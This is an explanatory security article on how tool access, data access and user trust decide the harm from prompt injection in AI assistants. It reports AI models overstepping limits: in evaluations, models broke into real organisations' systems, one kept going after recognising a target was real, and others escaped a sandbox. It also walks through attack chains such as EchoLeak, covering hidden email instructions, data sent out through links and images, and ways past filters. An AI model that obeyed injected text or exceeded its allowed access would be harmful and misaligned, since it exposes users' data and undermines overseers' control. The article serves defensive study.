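# How system access, data access and user trust change the impact of an AI vulnerability

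## Why can the same AI weakness be harmless in one product and serious in another?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now run inside mail programs, search engines, coding tools and office software. Each product inherits the faults of its model. A *weakness* is a property of a model or product that lets it behave in a way its makers did not intend. It becomes a *vulnerability* when someone can exploit it in a particular product, or when a user can trigger it by accident. The *impact* is the harm that follows. *Severity* is a rating of how bad the vulnerability is, which companies use to decide what to fix first.

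The same weakness that makes a translation app produce a silly sentence may cause a product with access to company files to send those files to a stranger. Much of the difference comes from which systems the model can act on, what data it can reach, and how readily users believe and act on what it writes. Four versions of a mail assistant illustrate this.

### One email, four assistants

Suppose a stranger emails someone an invoice. The stranger has typed instructions for any AI model that reads the email under the visible text, in white letters on a white background. Four products each use the same model, with the same weakness, to read this email.

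| Version | What the assistant can do | What the stranger can gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | Summarise text that the user pastes in | A false or misleading summary |
| B | Search the user's mailbox as well | Influence over answers about the whole mailbox, and private mail if there is some way to get it out |
| C | Send mail as well, once the user approves each message | Private mail, or a message in the user's name, if the user approves it |
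| D | Send mail without asking | The same, with nobody checking |

The model may follow the stranger's instructions because it has no firm way to tell them from the rest of the text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database. A programmer can mark a piece of input as data, and the database engine will then never run it as a command. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can label outside content as data or train the model to give priority to their own instructions, and both make an attack less likely to work. But David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove the fault entirely. If that is right, developers also have to limit what a misdirected model can do.

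In version A, the stranger can do very little beyond changing what the summary says. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $500 invoice containing an instruction to report the total as $50. A user with the invoice on screen would probably notice. A more careful attacker might make the summary end with a request to confirm bank details at a link, which could look more credible coming from the assistant than from an unknown sender. Either attack causes harm only if the user believes the summary and acts on it. The only private information within reach is whatever else the user has put into the conversation.

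Version B has a *tool*, which is outside software that the model can call, in this case to search the user's mailbox. The user no longer has to paste anything, since a search for something else may bring up the stranger's email. The model then processes the stranger's instructions alongside the user's private mail. Its answer still goes to the user's screen, so the stranger needs a way to get the private mail out. In *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) described a harmlessly labelled link whose address contains the stolen data, so that clicking it delivers the data. He also reported a variant that uses the address of an image, where displaying the image is enough. Chang and colleagues discuss a more unusual case, in which a model wrote out a string of control characters and the Mac's terminal program sent customer data out in a network request when it displayed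 them, although the model had called no tool for sending data. Whether version B leaks therefore depends partly on ordinary software around the model, and a developer who looks only at the list of tools could miss the risk.

Version C has a built-in way to send data out, because it can send email once the user approves. This makes the assistant an *agent*, a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. It can find a confidential message, draft an email to the stranger and ask for approval. The protection depends on how carefully the user checks the email and how clearly the approval window shows it. Chang and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send a report to a supervisor, while an injected instruction adds the attacker as a second recipient. The supervisor still gets the report, so the task looks finished. In version C, the user would be approving the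 email they asked for with one extra address.

Version D removes that check. David C's rule of thumb for such products is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. With a mail assistant, the attacker could write to the user's colleagues in the user's name. If the assistant can also delete mail, the attacker could destroy the evidence. Willison imagined an email with instructions for the assistant to forward interesting recent messages to an outsider, then delete them and the email containing the instructions.

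*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated assistant close to version D. Contestants wrote emails, and a simulated user asked the assistant for a summary or put a question to it. An attack counted only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the model called the sending tool with the right recipient and content. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. When the organisers later replayed contest attacks on other models, GPT-4o took the unauthorised action in 58% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 47%. However, people had refined those attacks over months, and newer models have since overtaken both of the models tested. Of 500 new attacks the team generated from the successful patterns, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

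This kind of success rate doesn't measure the damage an attack could do. In three of the contest's four levels, the attacker tried to make the assistant send the harmless word "confirmation". In the fourth, the attacker tried to make it send a profit forecast it had found in another email. The tool and the recipient were the same in all four levels, but only the fourth attack would have leaked information.

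### Jailbreaks and injections

The stranger's email is a *prompt injection*, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *indirect* because it arrives in content that the model reads while serving somebody else. In a *direct* injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups direct injection with the *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. People often mix up the terms, as Willison (2024) complained, and the confusion matters for judging harm. The harm from jailbreaking version A depends on what forbidden text the person obtains and what they do with it, whereas an indirect injection puts at risk a user who has done nothing wrong.

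Direct attacks can be harmless. In his own test, Willison got a translation app to answer like a pirate, and nobody was harmed because only he saw the answer. A direct attack can be more serious if the attacker's session can reach other people's systems. NIST gives the example of a user who manipulates an agent into running commands on the operator's database.

An indirect injection is illegitimate because it lacks authority. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a paper on agents that act without waiting for a request, accepts that a web page's author may decide what the page contains, but denies that this gives the author any right to redefine the user's task. The sender of an email is in the same position. An attack therefore can't always be recognised from its wording. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with the line "Send the completed report to the address below." If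 the user asked for a summary, the line is content to report. If the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate command, and an assistant that ignored it would be failing at its job.

### System access, data access and user trust

*System access* covers the tools, accounts and machines a model can act through, and its permissions on them. The definition includes permissions because a list of tools alone can mislead. Versions C and D have the same search and sending functions, and differ only in whether the assistant may send unsupervised.

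*Data access* is the information that a model can read or write, including files, messages, memory and training data. Version B differs from version A in what it can read, but write access is easier to overlook. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Chang and colleagues analyse, a document about Albert Einstein led the assistant to store a malicious instruction in its memory after the user answered a question about whether the summary was helpful. The instruction then affected later conversations. Version A would be open to the same attack if it had a memory, even if it still only summarised.

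*User trust* is how readily users believe a model's output and act on it without checking. Developers set access, at least in principle, but trust varies from user to user and probably from day to day. Version C is much safer than version D for someone who reads every recipient line, but it may be barely safer for someone who approves forty drafts in a morning.

"Trust" has other meanings in security that are easy to confuse with this one. An administrator whose account opens every mailbox in the company is a trusted user in the sense that the company has granted her broad permissions. If the assistant works through her account, those permissions matter a great deal, but as system access and data access. They don't show whether she believes what the assistant writes, and a trainee with a single mailbox may believe all of it. Chang and colleagues use "trusted" as a label that a product's policy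 puts on sources, so mail from inside the organisation might count as trusted and mail from outside as untrusted. Mail labelled trusted can still be malicious, because a colleague can send a malicious email or an attacker can take over a colleague's account.

### The five parts of an attack

*Red teaming* means testing a product by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user who runs into its failures. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which does this for the company's AI products, describes an attack in five parts:

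- The *system* is the model or application under test. Here it is the mail assistant, in one particular version.
- The *actor* is the person whose behaviour the testers imitate, in this case a stranger who knows the user's email address.
- The *techniques* are the methods used, here an indirect prompt injection in hidden text. Microsoft's full scheme also records the broader stage of the attack that a technique serves, and the exact steps for reproducing it.
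- The *weakness* is whatever in the system makes the attack possible. Microsoft uses the word for vulnerabilities too. In all four versions it includes the model's failure to separate instructions from content, and in version C it might include an approval window that hides the full list of recipients.
- The *impact* is what happens downstream, from a wrong total in version A to stolen mail in version D.

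The actor, the technique and the fault in the model are the same in versions A to D, but the impact changes because the system changes. The finding "the model follows instructions hidden in emails" would be accurate for all four products but would give their makers little help in deciding how urgently to act. This is one reason why Microsoft advises its testers to start from the impact, and why severity ratings have to take account of the product.

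The actor in Microsoft's scheme can be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, which could easily happen with the mail assistant. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long email thread in which a colleague once wrote that somebody should send the figures to the client. Version A might produce a slightly odd summary, while Version D might send the client a draft that nobody had finished checking. Because no attacker or malicious text is involved, the company's defences against attackers would have nothing to detect.

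### Where the idea came from

Researchers worked out much of this in early 2023, having mostly assumed until then that the person attacking a model was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), a paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues that first appeared that February, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that come in through retrieved content. It reports tests on a mock chat application the team built, with tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and a simple memory. All the tools returned prepared content, so no real system was at risk. With the email tools and the address book, a malicious message could get the model to send the same instructions on to the user's contacts, as a computer worm does.

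The team also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, where their attacks worked mostly by manipulating the user. In one session, the chatbot got a user posing as a journalist to reveal a name, then urged the user to follow a link that encoded the name. The paper already warned of *overreliance*, which means acting on a model's output more often than its accuracy warrants. The paper demonstrates that the attacks can work but gives little evidence of how often they do. One attack, against a code-completion tool, became much less effective inside larger programs.

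By April 2023, developers had begun to connect models to search engines, plugins and code interpreters. Willison wrote that month that this turned prompt injection "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability". His main example was a prototype that read a user's email aloud and sent replies on spoken instructions. He recommended showing the user each email before it was sent, which amounts to choosing version C over version D, but he acknowledged that an attacker could still trick the user into clicking a link. Microsoft later issued an official vulnerability number, CVE-2025-32711, for a prompt injection that arrived by email. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite it as evidence that such attacks already affect products in use.

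## How does access to other systems change the impact?

A language model only produces text. An injected instruction can delete a file or move money only if other software turns the model's text into an action and another system accepts that action. The harm depends largely on what those systems allow the account the model uses to do.

### From injected text to an action

In the mail assistant, the path from the stranger's email to a sent message has four steps.

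1. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with the inputs that each one takes. After processing the stranger's email, the model writes a request to call the sending tool and fills in the recipient and the text.
2. The program around the model reads this request and runs the tool with those inputs. Developers often build this program on a *framework*, a ready-made package of code for connecting models to tools.
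3. The tool signs in to the mail server under some identity. This may be the user's own account or a *service account*, which belongs to the software rather than to a person.
4. The mail server checks whether that account may send mail. It may, so the server sends the message.

The check in step 4 works as designed. It identifies the account that made the request but can't detect that a stranger's email prompted it. In a post on flaws in agent frameworks, Microsoft (2026) advises developers to treat any tool input that the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it. It also says the model "isn't the issue" because it is behaving as designed. That seems to understate the model's role, since the model followed a stranger's instructions. But the advice applies either way, and developers can act on it anywhere in steps 2 to 4.

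### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, at a company that sold time on shared machines. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the output destroyed the billing information.

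A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which it was using. A mail assistant is in a similar position because it has the user's authority over the mailbox and may follow instructions from anyone whose text it reads.

Hardy points out that the compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct at first. It became wrong when the company gave the compiler an extra permission. Similarly, a developer who gives a mail assistant a tool for sending email can create a vulnerability without changing the model.

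Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would have written the debugging output using a capability supplied by the user, and a user with no right to the billing file could not have supplied one for it. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is to run every action under the account of the person it is serving. This would keep the assistant out of other people's mailboxes, but it wouldn't stop the attack in the stranger's email, because the user is allowed to send mail.

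The problem can also arise between agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which draws on a year of work by the company's AI Red Team, describes products in which one agent assigns tasks to others. An agent controlled by an attacker can claim permissions it doesn't have, and the coordinating agent may accept the claim without checking it.

### What sets the limit of the damage

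The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, uses the term *excessive agency* for an application's ability to take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The term applies whatever caused the output, including the model's own mistakes and attacks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

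*Functionality* is what the tools can do. A developer may want a model to read documents, but choose a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them. Open-ended tools carry more risk. To save a file, a tool that only saves files is much safer than one that can run any command on the computer.

*Permissions* are what the receiving system allows the tool's account to do. A tool meant only to read a database may connect through an account that can also delete records, and a tool meant to open one user's documents may use an account that can open everyone's. The extra permissions may do no harm until an attacker gets around the tool's own restrictions. After that, only the account's permissions limit the damage.

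*Autonomy* is the freedom to take high-impact actions without anyone's approval, as version D of the mail assistant can.

OWASP describes an assistant that only needs to summarise mail but has a mail tool that can also send it. The developer could switch to a tool that only reads, sign in with read-only permission, or require the user to review and send every draft. OWASP offers each of these as a way to avoid the attack, but a read-only login is stronger protection than user approval. Approval depends on the user's attention, while a mail server will reject an attempt to send from a read-only login even if the user approves the message.

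The impact also depends on whether an action can be undone, which OWASP's three causes don't address directly. If an assistant files an email in the wrong folder, the user can move it, but an email sent to a stranger can't be taken back. Microsoft's AI Red Team recommends stricter approval for actions that people can't easily reverse and for those with a large *blast radius*, meaning that the effects of one failure spread widely. OWASP also suggests limiting how many actions a tool can take in a given period, which gives people time to notice a problem. This would help if an agent were deleting a thousand records one by one, but it would do little against a single large payment.

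The last property is whether the system the agent reaches gives access to others. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, argues that what matters about a compromised agent is what its identity can access next. His example is an incident involving Drift, a chatbot product from Salesloft. By his account, attackers compromised one environment, found credentials there and used them to get into further systems holding sensitive data, without any exploit specific to AI. If he is right, a developer who counts an agent's tools could easily underestimate its access. An agent that can read a single file has access to much more if the file contains an administrator's password. Van Tuyl works for SpecterOps, a security consultancy, and his evidence is professional experience rather than a count of incidents.

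Practitioners have become more worried about excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. But the ranking does not measure how often harm occurs. Prompt injection is first, yet OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make the top ten if incident counts alone decided the order. OWASP's explanation, which is plausible but hard to check, is that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

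### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

In a May 2026 post, Microsoft described two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. The flaws, both since fixed, could let an attacker use prompt injection to run code on the computer hosting the agent.

The flaw officially numbered CVE-2026-26030 was in a search function. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated it with an agent for finding hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model passed the city's name to the search tool. The framework then inserted the name into a line of program code and ran it. If an attacker got the model to pass on code instead of a city, the framework could run that too. The framework checked for dangerous code, but the researchers found a way past the check. With one prompt, they made the agent's computer open its calculator, a harmless way to show that an attacker could have started other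 programs. A developer who thought the agent could only look up hotels would have badly underestimated what it could do.

CVE-2026-25592 involved a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where code can run without affecting the rest of the system. Semantic Kernel let agents run code in a cloud sandbox and had a function for copying files from the sandbox to the host computer. The framework's developers mistakenly included this function among the tools the model could call, and the model could choose where on the host to put the file. Injected instructions could therefore make the agent write a malicious program in the sandbox, where it was harmless, and copy it to a place from which Windows would run it the next time someone signed in. A related flaw allowed private files to be copied from the host into the sandbox.

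| | CVE-2026-26030 | CVE-2026-25592 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected software | Python edition before version 1.39.4 | .NET edition before version 1.71.0 |
| What the attacker needs | A way to influence the agent's input | A way to influence the agent's input |
| What the agent must have | The search tool, using the in-memory data store and its default filter | The plugin for running code in the cloud sandbox |
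| Possible result | Code runs on the host | Files appear on the host, and can run at the next sign-in |
| Main repair | The filter accepts only approved kinds of code | The model can no longer call the copying function |
| Official base score | 10 in the CVE record, 9.9 from Microsoft | 10 in the CVE record, 9.9 from INCIBE |

The scores in the last row use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0 to 10 severity score for software flaws. MITRE's two CVE records, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) and *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), have the same rating for every component of the score. Both describe an attack over a network that needs few privileges and no action by another user. Microsoft's advisory on CVE-2026-26030 (2026) gives the same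 component ratings but a total of 9.9. *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, does the same for the other flaw. The 0.1 difference has no practical importance.

More importantly, these scores rate a flaw in a framework, while the impact occurs in a product. According to Microsoft's advisory, the attacker's code would run with the application's permissions, and only if the application exposes the search function to untrusted input. Suppose one company runs the hotel finder on an isolated machine with only a list of hotels, and another runs it on a server with the password to its customer database. Both would have a vulnerability with a score of 9.9 or 10, but the second company would have far more to lose. Microsoft labelled the flaw "Important" and judged exploitation unlikely. The CVE records include assessments from the US cybersecurity agency CISA,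 which had seen no exploitation of either flaw in February 2026.

Microsoft says that removing the model's access to the copying function was enough to break the whole attack chain in CVE-2026-25592. The model was still as easy to mislead, but it no longer had the tool the attack needed. Semantic Kernel is probably not an isolated case, since Microsoft's June 2026 report describes a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, another open-source tool for building agents, that started with untrusted web content.

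### Access that the testers did not know about

The developers of Semantic Kernel had given models a tool by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the same kind of mistake with a network connection. Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models with exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The models had internet access during these exercises because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, even though they were told in the prompt that they had none.

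Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its staff had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Four of the runs affected the same organisation. The models extracted credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact.

In another run, a model published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model hadn't chosen as a target, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, a model compromised an organisation's internet-facing application. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither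 had noticed anything.

The models were carrying out the task that Anthropic had set, without any injected instructions, and Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. In a sealed environment, the same behaviour would have harmed nobody and might have earned a good score, but the models had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about.

The models' behaviour still affected the outcome. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but convinced itself that the target was not real, while a newer internal model stopped once it concluded that it had reached a real system. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models. The models were also running without some of the safeguards on Anthropic's public products, which Anthropic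 says would have blocked the attacks. All of this is Anthropic's own account, and it was still discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR at the time.

Mentioning internet access in a prompt does not restrict it. In these tests, doing so probably made things worse, because the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic says its staff and Irregular's should have checked every possible route to the internet before the tests started.

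### What least privilege and sandboxing limit

*Least privilege* means granting only the permissions that a task needs. For agents, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that developers should withdraw or narrow the permissions when the task ends. Limiting permissions gives a model fewer ways to carry out a malicious instruction, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow one.

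RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, observes that developers often connect agents through accounts with very broad access because it is the quickest way to get a demonstration working. Models may then use that access when they don't need it. *FORTIS* (2026) tested this in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. Models tended to choose tools that required fewer inputs, even when they had the information a more limited tool needed. When a request concerned several items, they sometimes chose a tool that acted on everything, though they could have handled the items one at a time.

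*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that telling models how powerful each tool is cut premature use of over-powerful tools by half to two thirds in the larger models. But most models mainly delayed using the powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. The paper concludes that developers still need to enforce limits on tool use in software.

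The best test of enforcement would give the same model narrow permissions in one trial and broad permissions in another, then compare the damage from the same attacks. There appears to be no published experiment that does exactly this, but some are similar. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer (2026) built a system that hides high-risk tools from a model unless the current task calls for them and the user has authorised them. On a controlled benchmark, this eliminated the high-risk calls that injections were designed to cause, and the model could still complete tasks that needed authorisation. The security result is not very surprising, since a model can't call a tool that the software withholds. The result also depends on the assumption that the system can identify who authorised what, which may be the hardest part in practice.

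*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a system that restricts an agent's tool calls, and also measured its drawbacks. The tests used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs office, travel and banking tasks while some of the content it reads contains injections. A model first writes a plan from the user's request and the list of available tools, before anyone else's text can influence it. Ordinary code then compares every tool call with the plan. In one run, a user asked who was coming to an event, and the event's description contained an instruction to email an attacker. The system blocked the email because the plan allowed only calendar and contact lookups.

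Without protection, attacks succeeded in 45.7% of Shavit's test runs. The strictest version of his protection reduced this to 3.3%, but it also blocked or flagged at least one call in 40% of ordinary tasks with no attack. A looser version let the agent read the user's own data freely and dropped the rules about the order of steps. Attacks then succeeded in 4.3% of runs. This figure applies only if the system holds back calls it flags as suspicious as well as those it blocks outright. The looser version blocked calls outright in 8.8% of ordinary tasks but flagged calls in 27.6%, so the share of ordinary tasks disrupted is closer to 27.6% unless something reviews the flags. When Shavit had a second model review them, the share fell to 21.1%.

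A much simpler defence, in which a model selects the tools for a task in advance, did almost as well. It reduced attack success to 6.5% with no loss of usefulness on the benchmark. Most of the benefit in these tests seems to come from removing tools that the task doesn't need, while the finer rules add a little security but have considerable drawbacks.

Even so, limiting an agent to a few tools can't prevent every attack. *ToolFence* (2026) deals with cases where the agent needs a tool for its task and the attacker changes only the tool's inputs. For example, an assistant that has to send a report must have the sending tool, so the developer also needs some control over who receives the report.

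Shavit got his figures by replaying the logs of a model from 2024 and assuming that an agent whose call is blocked doesn't find another route. When he tried a current agent in a small live test, none of the attacks worked even without his system, so he couldn't measure any improvement. Another study suggests that newer models still need such limits. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, on 500 carefully crafted attacks each in two kinds of agent. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded against agents that chose each step as they went, and 79.05% against agents that planned first. Because the two studies' results differ so much, a developer has little basis for assuming that a particular model will resist the next attack.

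Sandboxing also limits damage, by separating the place where an agent works from anything valuable. If an agent deletes every file in a disposable copy of a project, the only loss is some computing time. This protection ends if the agent can get out of the sandbox. Anthropic's models went through an opening that nobody had closed, but a sandbox can also fail when it is set up as intended. Anthropic's account refers to OpenAI's disclosure, nine days earlier, that several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

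Complete separation would also make many agents useless. A mail assistant has to reach a mail server, and a coding agent has to deliver its code. Developers therefore make openings in the sandbox, and they need to restrict each one as carefully as any other tool. In CVE-2026-25592, the opening was a function for copying files. The repaired version checks where each file is going, even when the developer's own code calls the function.

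## How does access to data change the impact?

An assistant that can't delete files or move money can still leak a company's secrets if it can read them and there is some way to get them out. An attacker who can change what the assistant reads may also corrupt its answers for weeks. In both cases, the damage depends on where the assistant gets its data and whose permissions it uses.

### Where a model meets data

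A model bases each answer on what it learned in training and on its *context*, which is all the text the surrounding program supplies for that answer. The context can include the conversation so far, documents found by a search, material from connected accounts and notes saved from earlier conversations.

| Where the data is | What an attacker might learn | Who might alter it | Whom an alteration could affect |
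|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Passages the model has memorised | Anyone whose text the developer collects | Every user of the model |
| Current conversation | What the user has typed or pasted, and the answers | The author of anything the user pastes in | This user, until the conversation ends |
| Retrieved documents | Whatever the search returns | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection | Everyone whose searches cover it |
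| Connected accounts | Mail, files and chats the account can open | Anyone who can send something to the account | The account's owner, and anyone who shares its files |
| Long-term memory | Facts saved about the user | Anyone whose text gets the model to save a note | This user, in later conversations |

Training data is the hardest kind to control once a model has been trained on it. If a company trains a model on old customer complaints, the model may repeat parts of them to anyone who can use it. The company can't check permissions for each complaint, because the model doesn't keep them as separate records. The other four kinds of data reach the model only when the program around it supplies them, so a developer can decide each time what to include.

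Many workplace assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for text relevant to the user's question and adds it to the context. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that retrieved text makes answers more relevant by influencing what the model writes, and that malicious text can influence it in the same way. This makes a mailbox risky to search, because a stranger's email can appear in the same results as files from a shared drive, where few companies would let a stranger save anything.

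### A leak needs a route out

Private data in the context is no use to an outsider until it leaves. Suppose one assistant can read every personnel file but can only show plain text to the head of personnel, while another can write to anyone but reads only public web pages. An attacker might mislead either of them, but the first has no route out and the second has nothing worth taking. A developer who combined the two would create a serious vulnerability without adding any weakness to the model. (Willison's name for a system with private data, untrusted content and a route out is the "lethal trifecta".)

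Data can leave in four general ways:

- The attacker sees the reply. This happens when the attacker is the one talking to the assistant, as with a customer service chatbot, or can read a channel where the assistant posts.
- The assistant sends a message, as versions C and D of the mail assistant can.
- The assistant makes a web request. Opening a web page sends its address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain stolen data.
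- The interface displays a link that the user clicks, or an image that it loads by itself. Here the user's own software makes the request.

The route the data takes out of the system affects who could notice the leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. An email with hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address containing that data. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the request might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on a company's computers. The researchers who found the attack reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

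Developers can also miss a route even when they are trying to prevent leaks. Willison writes in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that he had been impressed by the design of Claude's web-fetching tool because it guarded against this kind of theft. In 2026, Ayush Paul found a flaw in that design.

### Whose permissions apply

How much an attacker could take depends largely on the assistant's permissions. For example, a trainee might receive a malicious email at a company where an assistant answers questions about internal documents. If the assistant searches with the rights of whoever is asking, the attacker can reach only what the trainee can open. If it searches through a service account that can open everything, the same email might expose the board's papers. The trainee could also ask the assistant for those papers, with no outsider involved.

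If an AI system searches only with the user's own access rights, a dishonest trainee can't use it to read restricted data, but an outsider can still exploit the rights of a user who has access, as in the confused deputy problem. *Architecting secure Gen AI applications*, a post for developers, warns that an attacker can hide instructions in an incoming email and have them run under a valid user's identity. If that user is the finance director, the attacker may reach the company's accounts even though every permission check works correctly.

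The user's permissions may also be much wider than anyone intended. Microsoft says that its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, opens only what the user already has permission to view. But People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* notes that outdated sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups can give employees access to confidential files. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, argues that workplace permission systems relied partly on the effort of searching to deter curious people, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired." He says he has seen many cases of agents revealing material to employees who shouldn't have seen it, though he gives no count and his company sells protection against such problems.

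Bargury doubts that companies can keep all sensitive data out of an agent's reach, and recommends that they focus on detecting misuse quickly. Detection seems necessary, but it can't recover a file that has already leaked. Correcting the sharing settings would also protect the company from employees who search without an AI.

Some developers instead give the assistant an account with broad data access and rely on the *system prompt*, their standing instructions to the model, to tell it to show users only the records they are allowed to see. This instruction is not an access control, because the forbidden record may already be in the model's context when it processes the instruction, and text from a user or an injected email could lead the model to ignore it. A user who was refused a salary table might get it by asking for a translation or claiming to be an auditor.

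A model can't be manipulated into revealing a record it never received. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies to use their existing access system to limit each search to the user's permissions, and to filter the results before they enter the model's context. If a person can't open a record through the ordinary application, an agent working for that person shouldn't be able to either.

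### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, tracked as CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, named it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both published accounts of it in June.

According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Copilot could search the user's mailbox, personal cloud storage, Office files, internal websites and Teams chats. An outsider couldn't talk to Copilot, and Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot couldn't send email by itself. It was therefore closer to version B of the mail assistant than to version D. The attack had to get past several defences:

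1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for finding and passing on sensitive information. Microsoft had a filter for prompt injections, but the email addressed its human reader and never mentioned AI, so the filter let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about some ordinary subject, and Copilot's search brought up the email. The model now had the stranger's instructions and the company's data in the same context.
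3. Following the instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive information and wrote it into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside websites, but its filter missed links written in a less common format.
4. The employee's browser requested the address, and the data went with the request.

The researchers built several versions of the last step, each requiring less from the employee. In the simplest, the employee had to click a link. An image would have loaded without a click, but Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites. The researchers then found a feature of SharePoint, an approved Microsoft service, that would fetch an outside address on request, but the employee first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar feature in Teams needed no invitation, so the data left as soon as the browser displayed Copilot's answer.

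EchoLeak was therefore *zero-click*, meaning that it needed no action by the victim beyond normal use of the product. The employee didn't have to open the email, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The employee was unlikely to notice anything afterwards, because the email also contained an instruction never to mention it, and Copilot left it out of its answer. Reddy and Gujral think the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

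The attacker could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's files, which is a lot of data but not a copy of the whole mailbox. The amount taken in any one theft would have depended on what the employee had asked about and could open. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* also makes the point about employee access, noting that an employee's own data can include sensitive content.

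Microsoft gave the vulnerability a CVSS score of 9.3, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which counts as high. According to the record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, both scores are based on a high loss of confidentiality and an attack that works over the network with little difficulty, no privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts effects beyond the vulnerable component and an attacker's ability to alter some data.

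There is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak against a real customer. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists it as not exploited and requiring no action from users. CISA also recorded no exploitation three days after publication, although it judged that attackers could automate the attack. Outsiders have to rely largely on Microsoft for this information, because it runs the service and victims would have had little to report.

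The only known EchoLeak attacks were demonstrations by researchers, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI product in real use. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The most novel part seems to be how little the victim had to do.

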